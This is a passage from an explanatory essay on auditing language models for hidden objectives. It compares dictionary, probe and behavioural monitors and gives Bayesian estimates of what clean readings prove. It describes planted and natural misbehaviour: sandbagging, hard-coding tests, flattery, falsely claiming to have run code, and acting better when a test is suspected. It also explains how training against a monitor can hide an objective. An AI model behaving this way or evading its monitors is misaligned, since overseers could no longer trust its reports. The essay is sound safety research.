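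These results come from corrected models. In the first KTO versions, about 11% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, and the models often went on to write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

How the researchers had trained a model made a large difference to the value of internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues compared chat alone with the average of five such tools: the dictionary, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which turns intermediate activations into word predictions) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points:

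| How the model learned the behaviour | SFT | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| From synthetic documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From example conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Honesty steering alone lowered the average by about 2.6 points, so the other four tools did slightly better than chat, but only on the easiest models to audit. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind improved success by more than 2.1 points.

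### Three behaviours and where detection failed

The dictionary's best result was on a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. This version had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained with SFT not to confess it. The investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. The dictionary's list included latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. None of these labels describes an objective, but they led the investigator to question the model about AI policy until the bias became clear.

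There are reasons to be cautious about this result. If the dictionary made no difference, an improvement at least this large would occur about 0.8% of the time by Fisher's exact test. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked the example from 56 models, so the chance of seeing at least one such improvement could be up to about one in three. The transcripts, in which the investigator follows up on the latents, are better evidence that the tool helped. However, this model was also one of the 12 on which they had tuned the tool's filter. The investigator succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and 15 of 16 with both scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. In eight runs with the dictionary, the investigator had the same kind of list but didn't reach the answer.

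When a problem is impossible, a second model writes code that passes only the given test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The dictionary surfaced a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the right subject. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for hard-coded test cases. The label was too vague to name the behaviour, but it could have prompted better questions, so the main failure was in the investigator's follow-up.

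No internal tool helped the investigator with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. This model behaves normally unless the user appears to work at Anthropic. The 50 fixed prompts probably never created that situation, so the behaviour wasn't active on the texts the dictionary read. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write messages as a user, worked better. The model often claimed to be from Anthropic in these messages, which gave the investigator the idea of testing how it treated such users. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with SFT. An auditor could combine the two methods by running a dictionary on the messages the model writes as the user.

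### Why evidence often didn't lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence but the investigator does no better. In one of their tests of the tools alone, a language model is given a tool's output and the true behaviour, and judges whether the output points towards that behaviour. This is much easier than coming up with the behaviour. Latents 30277 and 17006 have the same weakness as evidence, because the researchers who noticed them also knew the answer.

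Investigators often hardly used their tools, which is one reason scaffolding helped so much. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. On behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, investigators given the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs.

A tool can also distract the investigator from methods that would have worked. Petri's summaries helped the investigator find a model's tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong, raising success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But they lowered success on a behaviour about animal welfare from 60 to 37. Investigators that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from Petri. A long list of latent labels could have a similar effect, which might explain why internal tools made the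 investigator perform worse on the KTO models.

Better investigators may narrow this gap. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger investigator might well have followed up the programming latent. But it would still fail if the fixed prompts never triggered the behaviour, so auditors also need to let it choose which texts to run the dictionary on.

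### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones

These models are worth studying, partly because exploiting the flaws of reward models is a real problem in commercial systems, where it contributes to flattery. The replication's model also applied what it had learned to biases that weren't in its preference training, so it hadn't only memorized a list of tricks. But these models may be easier to audit than one whose objective arose during ordinary training, because researchers know exactly what they planted and usually planted it in a short, separate stage of training.

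The clearest evidence that the training method affects audit results comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models of about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read internal states still did far better on some of these models than on others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to the next.

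Two of the results suggest that current tests are too easy. Quirks were usually among the hardest to detect when Szablewski and colleagues put them into the data for the model's normal preference training instead of adding a separate training stage. Activation oracles identified the quirk in those models with an average accuracy of only 10.8%. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers, where accuracy averaged 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made no consistent difference, although earlier work had found that it hid quirks.

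They also tried dictionaries, but found little valid signal and left them out of the main comparison. This result may not carry over to large models, and none of the quirks was a goal. Still, the success rate on one kind of planted behaviour is a poor guide to the rate on another, let alone on natural behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with naturally occurring ones.

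A model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about its own behaviour learns to write about that behaviour as well as to show it. This probably makes dictionary latents for the subject more likely to fire, and it gives text completion something to reproduce. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with SFT. A model that developed its objective through reinforcement learning would not have been trained on such documents, so the models trained on example conversations are probably the better guide. Internal tools gave almost no benefit on the conversation-trained models.

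A natural objective could be easier to find than a planted one in some respects. Taylor and colleagues point out that a real sandbagger might have to reason about when and how to underperform, while their models had learned the policy directly. Such reasoning would give an auditor more to detect, in the model's written thoughts and perhaps in its latents. But a model that reasons about its strategy might adapt to avoid detection.

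A planted behaviour can also be weaker than its creators intended, in which case an audit that finds nothing may be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more often than the unmodified model did. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened these in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, using criteria set in advance for how clearly each model showed its behaviour, and then worked with seven. Anyone testing a dictionary on such a model should therefore first confirm that the behaviour appears on the texts they plan to use.

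Kane and colleagues also studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. The researchers' method trains a small share of a model's adjustable weights on obvious examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it more easily. When they trained 5% of these weights, Qwen's false claims about running code reached 64% of the level seen when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviours Qwen wasn't known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

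This method requires the auditor to guess the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. Neither behaviour is a hidden objective, but both would make good tests for a dictionary because nobody planted them and researchers already know which prompts trigger them. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B, so an auditor could check whether any latent predicts the distress before it appears in the model's answers.

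## How much a clean reading should count

With existing dictionaries, a reading that finds no hidden objective only lowers the probability that the model has one. How much depends mainly on how often the monitor would have caught such an objective. A clean reading could settle the matter if the dictionary contained every feature of the model and an auditor understood them all. Anthropic's interpretability team hoped in 2022 that this would become possible.

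### The hope of a complete catalogue

Enumerative safety is researchers' term for the hope that a list of all the model's features would let someone make a claim about every one of them, such as "none of these represents deceiving the user". With ordinary testing, the next test could always find a problem. The team thought a full list might catch "unknown unknowns", the problems that nobody thinks to test for. Superposition was the main obstacle, and Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* likewise presents the group's longer-term aims as hopes that depend on overcoming it.

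The team saw from the start that the simplest claim, that a model has no deception features, is too strong. Even a harmless model would have them, because it needs to represent deception to follow a crime novel. The team suggested a narrower claim, that the deception features play no part in certain computations. To support that, an auditor would have to know how the features connect as well as which ones exist.

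No dictionary comes close to being complete. Even the largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet lacks features for some London boroughs. No score would show that a dictionary was complete, because feature absorption can occur even when reconstruction is perfect. A hidden objective could also be an unusual combination of ordinary features, in which case no single feature would look dangerous.

Even a complete list would be hard to check. Suppose it had 12 million latents and an auditor read 3,000 of them at random without finding a dangerous one. The auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% are dangerous, which still allows for almost 12,000. A language model could read all 12 million, but even with 99.99% accuracy it would misjudge 1,200.

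### What a clean reading does to the probability

Without a complete list, the auditor has to work with probabilities. Let p be the probability of a hidden objective before the reading, d the monitor's detection rate, and f its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean reading:

```
p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]
```

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, a monitor with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% will miss 50 of them and give clean readings for 810 of the other 900. Of the 860 models with clean readings, 50 have a hidden objective, so a clean reading lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 5.8%.

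| Detection rate | Probability after a clean reading | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 25% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 52% |

If the monitor flags 10% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones, neither a flag nor a clean reading changes the probability that a model is harmful. If it flagged fewer than 10% of harmful models and still flagged 10% of harmless ones, a clean reading would slightly raise that probability.

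Reducing false alarms makes a clean reading only slightly more informative. If the probability of a hidden objective is 10% before the reading and the monitor detects 50% of hidden objectives, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% lowers the probability after a clean reading only from 5.8% to 5.3%, although it raises the probability after an alarm from 36% to 85%. For a clean reading to lower the probability from 10% to 1%, the monitor needs a detection rate of about 92%.

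### Why audit results don't supply these numbers

An audit's success rate is a poor substitute for a detection rate. The AuditBench investigator never declares a model clean, and every model it investigates has a hidden behaviour, so there is no false-alarm rate to accompany its success rates. Those rates also depend on the investigator and its chat access, as well as on the extra tool. They cover only 14 behaviours, which is a small sample for predicting the result on another one.

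The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game included harmless models. The blue team's first verdicts had a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and the only model the team cleared was a sandbagger. Five models are far too few to estimate either rate, and the team didn't use a dictionary, but the case shows that a confident all-clear can be worse than no verdict.

A detection rate measured on model organisms can also be too high for models under audit, because those models have usually passed other tests, which remove the objectives that are easiest to find. Suppose half of all hidden objectives are easy to find and half are hard, and the dictionary detects 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If earlier behavioural tests have the same two detection rates, then out of 100 objectives they leave 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. The dictionary would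 detect only 18% of those 50.

### When several monitors fail together

Adding more latents or more dictionaries helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. In the secret-role game that DeLeeuw and colleagues used, a single cause could have kept all four of the deception and misinformation latents inactive. An auditor who counted the four inactive latents as separate evidence of honesty would have been badly wrong.

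Dictionaries can also fail for the same reasons. Two trained on the same text tend to lack the same rare concepts, even if their random seeds differ, and two applied to the same prompts will both miss an objective that those prompts don't trigger.

Extra clean readings can add little if the dictionaries tend to miss the same objectives. Suppose three dictionaries each miss half of all hidden objectives and each have a 10% false-alarm rate, with independent false alarms. If their misses were also independent, all three would miss an objective 12.5% of the time, and three clean readings would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 1.9%. But suppose instead that 40% of objectives evade all three dictionaries, and that each dictionary independently misses a sixth of the rest. Each still misses half overall, but all three now miss the same objective about 40% of the time. Three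 clean readings then lower the probability only to 5.8%, about the same as one clean reading would, while using three dictionaries instead of one raises the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless model from 10% to 27%.

An auditor with a budget for three dictionaries would therefore do better to vary the layer, the training text and the prompts than to train the same dictionary three times.

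### What other kinds of evidence add

Methods that don't use a dictionary avoid more of the shared causes, though none avoids all of them.

| Evidence | What it avoids | When it can fail along with the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Missing latents, cut-offs, absorption | The objective isn't in the activations on those texts |
| Behavioural tests | All problems with reading internal states | The prompts never trigger the objective |
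| Training-data review | The need to trigger the objective | Nobody recognizes the relevant evidence |
| Descriptions of activations in words | Missing latents and fixed labels | The signal is weak, or at another layer |

A linear probe can check for a concept that the dictionary lost, provided the auditor has labelled examples that resemble the real case.

Behavioural tests depend on the model acting the same way when it can tell that it's being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative experiments using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. These results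 come from one unusual environment, but they suggest that good behaviour on tests is becoming weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. A dictionary could help here if it showed that the model suspected a test.

Training-data review looks for reasons a model might have acquired an objective. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1's training for signs that the model was thinking about its grader, and for cheating and lying in reinforcement learning. Such a review doesn't depend on the model revealing anything during a test. But training can have effects that are hard to predict from the data, as emergent misalignment shows.

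The newest of these methods, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the list of latents with sentences. One part turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Anthropic reports that NLAs detected awareness of being tested in evaluation transcripts where the model almost never mentioned it. It also reports that they detected this awareness in fewer than 1% of a set of real user conversations. Since a description can mention anything, nobody has to choose a watch list or hope that a rare concept has its own latent. But a faint signal changes the activation very little, so a description can probably omit it and still allow a good reconstruction, much as a sparse dictionary can.

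A second method is useful to the extent that it catches hidden objectives the dictionary misses. If it catches half of those objectives and has a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective from the 5.8% left by the clean dictionary reading to 3.3%. If it catches a fifth of them, the probability would fall only to 5.2%, however well the method performs on objectives the dictionary would have found anyway.

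### Training against the monitor

All the misses discussed so far are accidental. They would occur whether or not anyone used the dictionary as a monitor, and an auditor can estimate how common they are by testing stand-in concepts.

Training can also produce misses. If a model gets a lower reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training favours any change that prevents alarms. The model could lose the objective, or it could come to represent it in a form the monitor doesn't detect. This can happen without any intention to hide. Researchers have defeated activation monitors by optimizing against them. A detection rate measured before such training no longer applies afterward.

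A developer who never uses the monitor as a reward can still create a milder version of the same pressure by adjusting the training recipe until the alarms stop. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the risk of "Goodharting". The term comes from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

The 1,000 models from the Bayesian example show what is at stake. The monitor flagged 50 models with a hidden objective and 90 without one. Suppose the developer, instead of discarding these 140 models, trains them until they all give clean readings:

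| What happens to the flagged models | Clean models with a hidden objective | Probability after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discards them | 50 of 860 | 5.8% |
| Training removes the objective from all 50 | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Training removes it from 25 and hides it in 25 | 75 of 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Training hides it in all 50 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

Training on the monitor works better than discarding models only if it removes the objective in more than about 84% of the flagged cases. The monitor can't show whether the objective was removed, because its reading is clean either way.

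That is the main reason to keep a monitor out of training. The developer can still act on an alarm, for example by finding and fixing a coding environment that rewards cheating. This applies some selection pressure, but a person has to identify a plausible cause each time. An automatic penalty acts on millions of training steps without anyone checking what changed.

One argument for training on the monitor is that training on output quality, as developers already do, can teach a model to look good to its graders. A penalty on internal signs of deception could correct behaviour that graders would miss, and it might work best early on, before an objective has become established. Discarding a finished model is also very expensive, so a developer might be more likely to explain an alarm away than to start again.

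One compromise is to train on one monitor and keep another for testing. This works only if whatever hides the objective from the first doesn't also hide it from the second, and two dictionaries for the same layer may well be too similar. We know little about how often such training removes the objective, so holding back at least one quite different monitor seems safer. Developers can still read latents during training, as Anthropic did with reinforcement learning transcripts from Mythos Preview, as long as the readings don't feed into the reward.

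### What Anthropic claims from internal readings

During 2026, Anthropic moved away from dictionary latents in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Mythos Preview in April, it used a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", and explains that Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents mattered causally.

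The September card for Mythos 5.1 instead relies on an NLA in its section on the model's internals. An AI investigator read transcripts along with the NLA's descriptions and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one coding session, the model claimed that a new strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. The descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". In another case, the model handled a long conversation with an emotionally dependent user well, while the descriptions presented the conversation as a graded exercise. Anthropic concluded that the patterns resembled those in earlier models and didn't indicate significant misalignment.

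That conclusion leaves open whether the model has a hidden objective. The investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the analysis can explain visible problems but would mostly miss a model that behaved well while hiding its objective. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic warns that a sufficiently clever model might fool the assessment. The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", so it based the change on the model's behaviour rather than on internal readings.

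The same card also reports a more ordinary clean reading. Anthropic checked 500 transcripts from biological and chemical evaluations and 300 from cyber evaluations for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a grading model rated none above 1 out of 10. Finding no cases in 500 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. But this limit holds only if the grader would have recognized every case, and that condition matters far more than the sample size.

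By November, Anthropic was also using internal readings to measure how far to trust a model's other test results. An investigator with interpretability tools examined audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for how clearly awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how much less the behavioural evidence should count.

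Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training used, and the alignment assessment. Drawing on different kinds of evidence is the right approach, but these four aren't fully independent. The good record of earlier models presumably rests in part on similar assessments, so a blind spot in the methods would affect both.

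By Bayes' rule, a clean reading is evidence that a model has no hidden objective whenever the monitor's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. So it isn't enough to object, as a critic does in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, that part of the report's reasoning amounts to "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". The fair objection is that nobody has a good estimate of the detection rate for a model that acts in secret. Outside review hasn't supplied one either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for the evaluator METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so it could test Anthropic's reasoning but not add new readings of the model.

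### How far to rely on a monitor

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that the detection rate will ever be high enough for a guarantee. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doesn't expect current research approaches to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. Interpretability methods make errors, and there is no ground truth to check them against. Proving that deception is absent is especially hard. But Nanda thinks behavioural methods also have fundamental limits, since an intelligent enough system can get around them, and so recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

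Others are more sceptical. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when countering deceptive models. AuditBench gives this view some support, since the tools that performed best on it didn't read internal states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He writes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and characterize what dangerous knowledge a model has. That is close to the original hope of enumeration, and it would need a much more complete catalogue than any current dictionary provides.

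Nanda and the stronger sceptics disagree partly about whether a monitor justifies the resources it takes. A safeguard that catches only 20% of what the others miss is still worth having if it takes little effort to run and its false alarms don't use up the auditors' time. An auditor who already has a public dictionary for the right model can run it with little effort. One who would have to train a dictionary from scratch might get more from a linear probe or more varied behavioural tests. Nanda has moved in this direction too, telling 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes", a simple technique that works.

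An alarm raises a different problem from a clean reading, because someone has to act on it. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubts that evidence from internal states alone would convince others that a model is deceptive. If that's right, a dictionary monitor may be most useful for helping auditors decide where to look, since behaviour they can reproduce would be more persuasive than a list of latents.
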